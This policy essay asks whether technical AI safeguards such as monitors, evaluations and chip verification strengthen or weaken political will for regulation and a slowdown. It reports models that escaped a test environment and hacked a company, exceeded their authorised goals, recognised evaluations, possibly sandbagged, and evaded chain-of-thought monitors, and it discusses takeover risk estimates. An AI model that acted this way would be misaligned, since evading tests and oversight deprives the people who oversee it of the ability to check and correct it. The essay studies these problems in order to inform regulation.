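# Do technical AI safeguards help or hinder the political will to regulate and slow AI?

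## The question and the terms it needs

People try to make artificial intelligence safer through technical safeguards and through rules. Technical safeguards, which many authors call mitigations, are measures that lower the chance of harm from an AI system or its use, such as safety training, monitoring, and limits on who may use the system and for what. Governments, and sometimes companies acting together, make the rules. These range from reporting duties to treaties, and the strongest would make developers build more capable systems more slowly. Many people support both safeguards and rules but disagree about whether safeguards make rules more or less likely.

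To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a frontier AI developer (one of the few companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) finds a cheap way to catch its model's bad behaviour. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* already advertises a similar safeguard, a monitor for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. The monitor blocks dangerous actions, such as deleting a code repository, as the agent attempts them. By Apollo's own figures, it catches 93% of high-severity failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. In September 2026, OpenAI announced alongside its GPT-6 Astra model that it was broadly deploying monitoring for misbehaviour.

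Now suppose a legislator proposes a law requiring every developer to run such a monitor. The monitor's existence might make the bill easier to pass, because companies can no longer claim that the requirement would cripple them, and the one that already pays for monitoring would like its rivals to pay too. It might also weaken support for the bill by making the problem look handled. A company witness could say as much at the hearing, and voters who were nervous in the spring could have lost interest by autumn.

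The legislator would also have trouble finding out how well the monitor works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, looked at the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to review their own agents' activity after the fact. It concluded that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of these systems from what the two companies publish. It is easy to see that a safeguard is cheap but much harder to see how well it works, so both stories remain plausible.

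### Misalignment, political will and the price of safety

Much of the dispute concerns misalignment, one of four kinds of severe risk from highly capable AI that Popa, Jain and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, distinguish. The others are misuse by people, mistakes and structural risks. A summary of their approach, *Addressing Misalignment*, describes misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developers. Its first line of defence is to train the model so that it is not inclined to do harm. Its second is to guard against harm in case that training failed, for example with monitoring and access controls. The monitor in the legislator's bill belongs to the second line and does not change what the model is inclined to do.

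Political will is how much governments, companies and voters will give up to make AI safer. This includes what they would lose through delay, which for some proposals is nearly the whole loss. A slowdown is a deliberate delay in building more capable AI, by one company, by one country or by agreement between countries. The best-known current proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the group as believing that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

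The safety tax is the speed, money or usefulness a developer gives up to make a system safer. For Apollo's monitor it is the 3–5%. Some safeguards have an even lower tax. In 2025 Anthropic reported that very small detectors, which read a model's internal activity to spot attempts to get dangerous help from it, did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size and needed virtually no extra computation. Anthropic added that the detectors still needed testing against attackers who adapt. Other measures could have a high tax, and the tax is highest when a developer holds back a finished model because it cannot make the model safe.

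In an older essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed how high a tax society could bear. He thought there was a good chance of coping if safe systems are 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but that coping with a tenfold gap was pretty unlikely. His reason is that money invested in the more productive, unsafe systems compounds faster. He calculated that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of those investments by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so even a few defectors would soon matter.

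A developer's safety budget is the largest safety tax it is willing or obliged to accept. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain misaligned AI, uses this idea in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* to separate two ways of making a company safer. One is to invent techniques that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, and the other is to increase the sacrifice the company will make. The techniques come mostly from engineers, while raising the budget takes political will, inside the company or outside it.

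A company sometimes raises its own budget through a voluntary commitment, a public safety promise that no law enforces and that the company can take back. Events such as warning signs sometimes raise the budget too. A warning sign is a visible incident or test result that shows AI is dangerous before a catastrophe happens.

### Four kinds of technical work

"Technical safety work" covers activities with quite different political effects, and an argument that is sound for one may be wrong for another.

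The most familiar safeguards are those in deployed systems, such as monitors, misuse detectors and safety training. They lower risk directly in products people use today. They are also the work most likely to calm the public, because a model that misbehaves less often gives people less to be alarmed about. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader could take that result as progress or as evidence that the problem is under control.

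An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It produces information that can strengthen or weaken the political will to regulate AI, but it does not by itself make a system safer. OpenAI modelled one evaluation on a July 2026 incident in which one of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The evaluation measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised goal when the task is hard or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The same test produced one result that could serve as a warning and another that could serve as an advertisement.

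Verification means checking from outside that a company or country keeps to a rule or agreement. Its tools include devices that monitor data centres, records of where AI chips have gone, and inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the text of *AI 2040*, describes how these would work in a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move the chips into data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. The planners estimate that tracing would find 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would be ready in one or two years. Such tools do almost nothing for safety until there is an agreement to verify. They seem unlikely to make anyone less worried about AI, and a government could use their absence as an excuse not to act.

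Long-range alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliable even when they are more capable than the people overseeing them. It may produce nothing that a company can deploy this year. In *AI 2040*, the world stops advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, keeps those systems in closely guarded data centres, and sets them to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten explains that, in the best case, these systems would replace present-day AI with a more mathematical kind whose good behaviour researchers could prove. This research takes time, which is a reason to slow AI development, but optimism about it is a reason to think a slowdown unnecessary.

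### What different amounts of political will buy

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research ranks strategies by how much political will they need. Each step down the list means fewer willing parties and less time to work on safety before AI systems become too capable for people to manage. People who work on these questions now commonly use the ranking as shorthand.

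| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead over competitors, two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside an unwilling company | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically nothing |

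Greenblatt estimated the risk that AI systems take control from humanity at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Within a year, in the numbers he gave with *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, he raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% and estimated the risk under Plan D at about 45%. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the size of the revision shows that they are very uncertain, but in both sets of estimates the risk is much lower under Plan A than under the other plan cited here.

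Despite the 2025 ranking, Greenblatt argued that most effort should go into Plans C and D rather than Plan A, because he thought C and D were the likelier circumstances. Under Plan E, he argued, the priority should be to raise political will. The alignment roadmap he wrote with Thomas Larsen in 2026 is for Plan C. It assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, whose managers will accept very burdensome measures, including a slowdown of several months. Even so, they describe a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of the plan. They also devote some technical work to political ends, namely better verification technology and demonstrations of risk that might persuade governments to make sacrifices for more time.

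A ranking like this helps people decide what to do with a given amount of political will. The dispute over safeguards is about whether work on them changes that amount. A monitor that a small team builds under Plan D might give a government something to require, and so help bring about Plan B. It might also make Plan D look good enough, which would reduce the pressure for Plan B.

### Complements in effect, and crowding out

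People mix up two questions about safeguards and rules, one about risk and one about politics. Safeguards and rules are complements in effect if each reduces risk more when the other is present. Safeguards crowd out rules if they lower the political will for rules or a slowdown, and they crowd in rules if they raise that will.

There are decent reasons to expect safeguards and rules to be complements in effect. Only the companies that care will install a safeguard if no rule requires it, and a company that has no safeguard can comply with a strict rule only by not building or not selling the system. Christiano's essay partly supports treating them as substitutes, since he writes that technical strength can compensate for social weakness, and a perfectly safe technique that sacrificed no efficiency would indeed leave little for rules to do. But his estimates of what society can handle imply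 that each also depends on the other over a wide range of efficiency. He would rather see safe systems go from 10% to 90% of the efficiency of unsafe ones than from 1% to 10%, because at 90% a modest amount of regulation or informal cooperation could plausibly close the gap.

None of this settles the political question, and the two questions can have opposite answers. The invented numbers below give the risk of a catastrophe in four situations.

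| | No rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20% | 14% |
| Safeguards | 19% | 10% |

Without rules, safeguards lower the risk by 1 percentage point. With rules, they lower it by 4 points, from 14% to 10%. Safeguards and rules are therefore fairly strong complements in their effect on risk.

The expected risk also depends on how likely rules are to pass. If that chance is 40% when nobody develops the safeguards, the expected risk is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 20, or 17.6%. If somebody does develop them, the chance of rules becomes *q*, and the expected risk is 10*q* + 19(1 − *q*), or 19 − 9*q*. With *q* still at 40%, that gives 15.4%. If the safeguards calm people and *q* drops to 30%, they have crowded out rules, but the expected risk is 16.3%, still lower than 17.6%. If *q* drops to 10%, the expected risk is 18.1%, and the world would have been safer without the safeguards. They do net harm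 only if *q* falls below 1.4 ÷ 9, or about 16%.

So a person can believe that safeguards and rules work best together, and that safeguards weaken the case for rules, and still be right to build safeguards, unless the weakening is severe enough. Evaluations can instead lower risk by making rules more likely. A frightening test result leaves the risks in the top row unchanged, but if it raises the chance of rules from 40% to 50%, the expected risk falls from 17.6% to 17%.

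The 16% threshold depends heavily on how much the rules achieve. Suppose a slowdown replaces the ordinary rules and cuts the risk to 5% by itself and to 4% with safeguards. If the slowdown has a 40% chance without safeguards, the expected risk is 14%. With safeguards, the expected risk in percent is 19 − 15*q*, where *q* is the chance of a slowdown, and the break-even point rises to one in three. Safeguards that lowered the chance of a slowdown from 40% to 30% would now be harmful, although the same drop did not make them harmful in the first example. People who expect most of the safety to come from a slowdown therefore have much more reason to worry about small losses of political will than people who have modest rules in mind.

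Whether safeguards do harm also depends on how likely the rules were without them. Under the numbers in the table, if that chance was less than one in six, no amount of crowding out could make the safeguards harmful, because the expected risk would be above 19% without them and at most 19% with them.

The arithmetic covers whether a rule passes but not which one. The cheap monitor could make a law requiring monitors more likely and a slowdown less likely. That would be both crowding in and crowding out, and whether the trade was good would depend on how much of the danger a monitor can catch.

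## The view that cheap safeguards make rules easier to adopt

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first broad AI safety bill because he found it too burdensome for developers. A year later he signed a lighter one, usually called SB 53. It creates no new liability for harm done by AI systems and concentrates on transparency and risk management, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York enacted its own law that December and soon amended it to match California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed with a law that adds a yearly independent audit for large developers, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated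 transparency "the right starting point."

People who think cheap safeguards make rules easier to adopt argue that most opponents object less to a rule's aim than to the expense, delay and lost usefulness it causes. A cheaper safeguard reduces these burdens, so some opponents drop their objections. Once a leading company uses the safeguard every day, its competitors will also struggle to convince legislators that nobody could comply. The precedent usually cited is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals.

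The point about feasibility got stronger in December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. A legislator who wants to require audits can now name six companies that have accepted them.

A leading company may even ask for rules itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly asked Congress to regulate all frontier developers, most recently in a letter. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the letter received a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

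Some of the reluctance to regulate AI is about the cost of compliance. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who wrote that some ideas in an Anthropic-drafted bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected to the bill's threshold, which would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, roughly a hundredth of what the leading models use. In late November he said that this could impose costs on smaller developers and favour better-funded ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Taken at face value, a higher threshold or cheaper compliance could meet that objection.

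But Sacks had also told an interviewer in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Someone who thinks the danger is mostly imaginary has no reason to spend even a little money to prevent it. The claim that opponents mostly object to cost rests on public statements like these, but people often have several reasons and give the most respectable one.

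California's SB 53 was cheaper than the vetoed bill because the legislature asked for less, not because of any technical advance. The episode is decent evidence that politicians respond to the cost of regulation, but much weaker evidence that better safeguards lower that cost.

### The safety-usefulness model

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has modeled how a better safeguard affects a single company, though not a legislature. In his model, each combination of safeguards a developer could use provides some safety but reduces usefulness. Many combinations can be ruled out because another would provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness. The rest form a Pareto frontier, along which the developer can get more safety only by giving up more usefulness. The developer's safety budget determines where on the frontier it stops.

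The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the two ways to improve matters. It gives the risk of a catastrophe for one developer before and after somebody invents a better monitor.

| Usefulness given up | Risk with the old techniques | Risk with the better monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 16% | 12% |
| 10% | 13% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 7% |

Suppose a developer is willing to give up 5% of usefulness for safety. A better monitor lowers the risk at every level of sacrifice, and at 5% it cuts the risk from 16% to 12%. Without the better monitor, persuading the developer to give up 20% of usefulness would cut the risk to 10%. Doing both would cut it to 7%.

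The argument from cost reads the same table in the other direction. A government that wanted to hold the risk to 12% would be asking this company, under the old techniques, for more than a tenth of its usefulness. With the monitor it would be asking for a twentieth. The rule has not changed, and its price has fallen by more than half. (A company under no such rule might spend the gain on speed instead of safety.)

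Shlegeris considers two situations, and cheap techniques help in both. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs completely but has to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks it would be disastrous to let that competitor catch up. Lobbying this company achieves little, because it already makes the trade-offs the advocate would make in its place. A better technique helps, and so does anything that gives the company more time. Shlegeris draws the awkward conclusion that capability research increases the safety budget, since a company that can progress faster can spend more on safety. He adds that the effect is weaker than it sounds because advances leak to rivals through products, hiring, conversation and hacking. A rule that slowed the competitor as well would also give the company more time, which is one reason a careful company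 might ask for rules on everyone.

In the other situation, the developer does not share the advocate's worries, or ranks them far lower, but can be pressured. The clearest case is when valuable employees could threaten to quit. The company agrees to make changes up to some total cost, and the employees choose which ones. They pick the changes that reduce risk the most for the money, and because they work there, they can see whether the company keeps its word. Cheaper techniques let them reduce risk more within the same budget. If the developer differs from the advocate only in thinking the danger smaller, convincing evidence of the danger also raises the budget, and Shlegeris expects the company to be grateful for the evidence.

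### When the company has to satisfy somebody else

Legislatures fit neither situation well, as Shlegeris acknowledges. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff adopts whatever measures satisfy them. If the pressure comes from employees who haven't thought their opinions through, the company will choose the measures that appease them while reducing usefulness least. Outside risk assessors who must defend their verdict will concentrate on the parts of safety they can justify to their audience, and the company will work on those parts. Lawmakers have to pick countermeasures in advance, favour ones that outsiders can check, and deal with lobbyists who rewrite the text.

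Shlegeris thinks this kind of pressure is plausibly more important than the tidier case of bargaining with employees. How much usefulness a company would lose is still a good predictor of what it can be made to do, but perhaps doesn't explain most of the outcome. It also matters how easily people understand the request, which groups happen to like it, and whether anyone outside the company can verify compliance.

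A legislator might have to choose between requiring a monitor that adds 4% to running costs and requiring companies to keep complete logs of what AI agents do and open them to an inspector, which adds 8%. Only the company can judge how well the monitor works, but an inspector can find out whether the logs exist, so the logging rule could easily have a better chance of passing even though it costs twice as much. GovAI found that outsiders cannot judge the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, which puts monitors at a political disadvantage however cheap they become.

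The simple model would hold under a rule like the 12% limit in the table's example, because a company could meet the limit by whatever means cost it least. Shlegeris considers such a rule implausible. He expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% chance of AI takeover per year, and he thinks governments that believed this would find it insane and do something far more drastic than set a limit. If a law does require companies to show that their risk is below some threshold, he expects the threshold to be strict enough but the assessments to be inaccurate.

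This affects which techniques are worth inventing. Shlegeris wants more techniques that still work when a company implements them half-heartedly. That is one reason he has favoured AI control, meaning methods that keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Outsiders can test those methods more reliably than they can test whether a model has good intentions.

Shlegeris used to put more weight on how few resources a safeguard needs. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) imagined a company that pays lip service to AI risk but employs ten people who are seriously worried about misalignment. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and very little political capital, and the company will roll back any safeguard that makes a colleague's work harder. Their measures therefore have to use few resources and be very easy to comply with, and ideally the ten do all the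 complicated parts themselves. He argued that such a group could still reduce the risk substantially, and that outside researchers should prepare techniques for it now.

Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* doubted that measures with so little disruption exist. One, drawing on experience at Google, wrote that approximately zero useful measures make nobody's workflow harder, though reviewing agents' activity afterward might come close. The same commenter put the team's likely share of computing power closer to 0.3%. Ten people among a thousand researchers would suggest 1%, but a company would give them less if it found their work less useful than other research.

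In the 2026 essay, Shlegeris still calls a few insiders with cheap techniques a reasonably likely source of safety, but he is less keen on this route than he was and relatively keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also worries that years of thinking from the company's side biased him towards asking how best to use weak influence, and away from asking how to change companies substantially.

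Yet he has also complained that AI safety researchers spend far too much time on scenarios with enough political will for costly, inconvenient safeguards. In a comment he gave two reasons. Company employees do not want to make their employer look reckless by saying honestly how little delay it would tolerate. People outside the companies are uneasy about discussing cheap measures openly because they fear lowering expectations and hope that a large demand, once refused, will make a smaller one look modest.

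The outsiders' fear is a real problem for the argument from cost. Publicising a cheap safeguard shows legislators what would be easy to pass, but they may then require nothing more. Keeping quiet about it is also risky, because legislators who have heard only about expensive safeguards may conclude that none are affordable.

### How large the safety tax is

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the best-known estimate of what American safety rules would cost. It covers the requirements shared by the California and New York measures and a proposed federal bill. Large developers would have to publish a safety policy and a description of how their models should behave, and could not retaliate against whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether their models could, for example, hack critical infrastructure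 or help create biological weapons, and tell the government if so.

He began with the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, which do similar testing on budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year, and rounded up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. That is about 0.03% to 0.1% of the $25–75 billion that training GPT-6 would likely cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He allowed perhaps another 1% for the next round of requests, which he expected to be outside audits and tracking the location of chips. Adding 2% to training costs would reduce an American lead of ten times China's computing power to about 9.8 times.

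Nine-tenths of the first 1% is therefore an allowance for friction that a few insiders suggested informally. Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, disputed it in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon. He argued that testing is never strictly separable from the rest of an organisation. Facebook's legal department has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in his view it slows the business by far more than that. He granted that the department presumably prevents enough trouble to be worth having. He also doubted that the young stars AI companies recruit want more compliance work.

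Alexander answered in the comments that his tenfold allowance already covered friction, so raising it would count friction twice. Krishnan replied, also at Strange Loop Canon, that he accepted 1–2% as a reasonable insider's figure for the extra cost. He objected that Alexander was treating friction as a tax rather than a structural limit on speed.

The distinction matters because a delay that looks minor over a year can use up a large part of a company's lead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that the coming Astra model might have critical hacking ability. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models. It also held back its largest planned run. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, but it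 is more than a third of the 35 to 40 days that analysts at the bank Barclays reckon a lagging Western company usually takes to catch up with a frontier model.

Rules reduce this problem when they bind the rivals too, because everyone then loses the same two weeks. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Alexander and Krishnan were arguing about the race with China.

OpenAI also says that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) being monitored. Apollo advertises 3–5% for its monitor. OpenAI's system begins with small detectors like Anthropic's, which run at every step, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of compute. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic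 says such detectors use almost no compute, so the investigators presumably account for most of the 20%. A spokesperson said the 20% figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Barclays extended the 20% to the whole industry. *“AI安全”的市场意义* ("The market significance of 'AI safety'"), a September article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises the bank's calculation. Barclays expects the industry to spend $246 billion on computing in 2027 and assumes that about $219 billion of it would need monitoring. A fifth of that is $44 billion, or 18% of the total. This is probably too high, since Barclays applies the rate to all inference, including ordinary customer use, while OpenAI's August requirements covered certain training runs and tests, and the use of its most capable model with tools.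 Barclays thinks the companies can absorb the expense for now, because some of them earn gross margins above 80% on inference.

The bank treats outside auditors as a minor expense, which fits the little evidence there is. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies bill for AI use, and that OpenAI paid. That is less than 2% of the $25 million Alexander allowed for a year of testing.

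Alexander's 1–2% and OpenAI's 20% are compatible because they cover different safeguards. Alexander's figure is the cost of disclosure, testing and audits, while OpenAI's is the cost of monitoring its models as they work, which was not among the requirements on his list. The rules that have passed so far are cheap partly because they require little. One of Krishnan's readers observed that the leading companies, with the possible exception of xAI, already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. Such a law costs those companies almost nothing extra, but it prevents them from quietly dropping these practices and requires companies that lag behind to adopt them.

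Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies because much of its cost is fixed. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. That amount is negligible for a training run that costs billions, but it is about 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system. Sacks's complaint on behalf of start-ups is therefore stronger than the complaint that testing rules would cripple OpenAI. The paper proposes automating compliance, because AI systems are growing and changing faster than human experts could check them, however much companies spent. If that works, engineers would make the rule itself cheaper to comply with, including for the companies least able to pay.

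None of these percentages deserves much trust. An analyst at AEI called compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable" in 2025, and the ones here come from a blogger's arithmetic, a company describing its own safeguards and a bank advising investors. Opponents may also be objecting to future costs. Krishnan warned that regulation ratchets upwards, as it did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 2001. Alexander conceded that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones, and the outside audits he expected next are already law in Illinois. But he argued that small rules now might prevent much heavier ones after a disaster, when governments overreact. That gives industry a reason to accept cheap rules, but it may also lead people who want heavier rules to reject the cheap ones.

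A law requiring monitoring like OpenAI's would demand more than any of the measures whose costs Alexander estimated. Because OpenAI already does this monitoring, a company witness would find it hard to call the requirement impossible, but could cite OpenAI's 20% figure to argue that it would be ruinous. The law would be easier to argue for if someone first reduced that figure to Apollo's 3–5% without making the monitoring worse, and could prove this to people outside the company.

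## The view that tests and verification tools make rules possible

Some people who work on AI policy care more about whether anyone outside the company can check a safeguard than about what it costs. In their view, politicians can only regulate what somebody can measure, so people who build tests and inspection tools make more laws and treaties possible.

A law that demands strict security for any model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon works only if someone can find out which models have that ability. If nobody can, the legislature must either burden thousands of harmless models or let each company judge its own. A court hearing a case against one of those companies would have little evidence except the opinions of hired experts.

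A treaty needs measurement even more, because no court has authority over the parties. A government that slows down its own AI companies bears the burden of delay immediately, but gets the full benefit only if its rival slows down too. How often inspectors must catch cheating depends on the penalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains 10 from cheating if nobody notices and loses 15 in sanctions and trade if it is caught. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 10 ÷ (10 + 15), or 40%, so inspectors can miss more than half of it and still deter it. But if other countries would do little about a breach, and a government that is caught loses only 2, inspectors have to catch more than 83% of cheating, so weak political will makes the technical job harder. Inspectors also have to discover a breach before the cheating government has built the dangerous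 system.

### How a rule uses a test

A rule that relies on an evaluation usually has a threshold, a test of whether a model has crossed it, a safeguard that the developer must then apply, and an outside check. The European Union has come closest to writing this sequence into law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, the same figure that Sacks objected to in Anthropic's bill. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of such models one way to meet the Act's safety duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties also bind companies that don't sign.

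A developer that signs must define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It tests whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, manipulate people harmfully, or lead to a loss of human control. It specifies the safeguards for each tier, and may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Independent evaluators also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer then reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

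The law sets the 10²⁵ figure, but the developer defines the tiers that describe actual danger. This is a large concession to developers, and it is hard to avoid while regulators have no test of their own that they trust. People who want stricter rules have a good reason to want better tests, because a regulator with a reliable test could define the tiers itself.

OpenAI follows a similar sequence under its own Preparedness Framework, which no law enforces. It announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking as a result. The model's November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first OpenAI has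 released that also meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the model's system card, or safety report. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

The same release shows what an outside check can add. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before the public. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of the model, including one with the separate biological filters switched off. That variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models in the same condition had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

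Variants with the full set of protections had refused all along, so ordinary users would probably never have encountered the flaw. Still, one layer of defence was weak, and SecureBio, an outside tester, could catch it before release only because OpenAI provided versions with some protections removed. Under a law that required outside testing but guaranteed access only to the finished product, testers might have missed the problem.

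### When a model recognises the test

Flaws in a test weaken any rule that relies on it, and one flaw is getting worse as models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated. Such a model may behave better during the test than in ordinary use, or hide an ability that would trigger restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging.

In OpenAI's evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised goal. But six days after the model's release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised interpreting the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

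*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a sharper criticism. It argues that Astra probably found a contrived test, apparently the same one, easy to recognise. In at least half the cases the model reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and measures it by having another model read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning Astra writes out before answering. But a more capable model may recognise more tests and write about it less, so a falling count of metagaming could be either good news or very bad news.

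The results for GPT-6.2 Astra do not ease doubts about the reliability of tests. OpenAI reported that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The two models performed about the same on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz sees the equal scores as a step backward, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows. He also wondered whether the new model was sandbagging when it did slightly worse on some biology tests, though he had no direct evidence.

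If models can recognise tests, a law that relies on test results could become weaker without anyone amending it. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model misbehaves in more than 5% of test cases. The model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises no tests, it scores 10% and the developer must add safeguards. If it recognises 60% of them, it scores 4% and the developer doesn't have to, and may honestly believe that the model has improved.

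Some tests are less reliable than others when a model can tell it is being tested. A model that breaks into a well-protected system during an evaluation has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being tested, but a failure to break in is much weaker evidence that it can't. Rules that impose duties when a model succeeds at something dangerous can therefore rely on a positive result, though they may miss some models. Rules that clear a developer when nothing bad happens are much less reliable, and these include most rules based on tests of whether a model has good intentions. Whether these rules work depends partly on the testers' skill at building situations that a model takes for real.

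### Counting computation instead of testing models

Regulators can avoid this problem by limiting the computation used to train a model, which the model cannot disguise by behaving well. The most detailed treaty proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long convinced that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They want a halt that might last decades. They would rather set limits by capability, but say that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before it is trained.

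The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. Other countries would join for access to AI chips or under pressure. The agreement would divide new training runs by size.

| Computing operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who check the code and allow only approved methods |
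| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

The ban would start slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of that kind, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving, so the same computation produces more capable models.

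To enforce these limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

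The figure of 16 is based on training time. Sixteen H100s at half capacity perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in a common low-precision format, so they reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore train a small model, but would need impractically long to train a prohibited one.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Governments would support the search with sales records, mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

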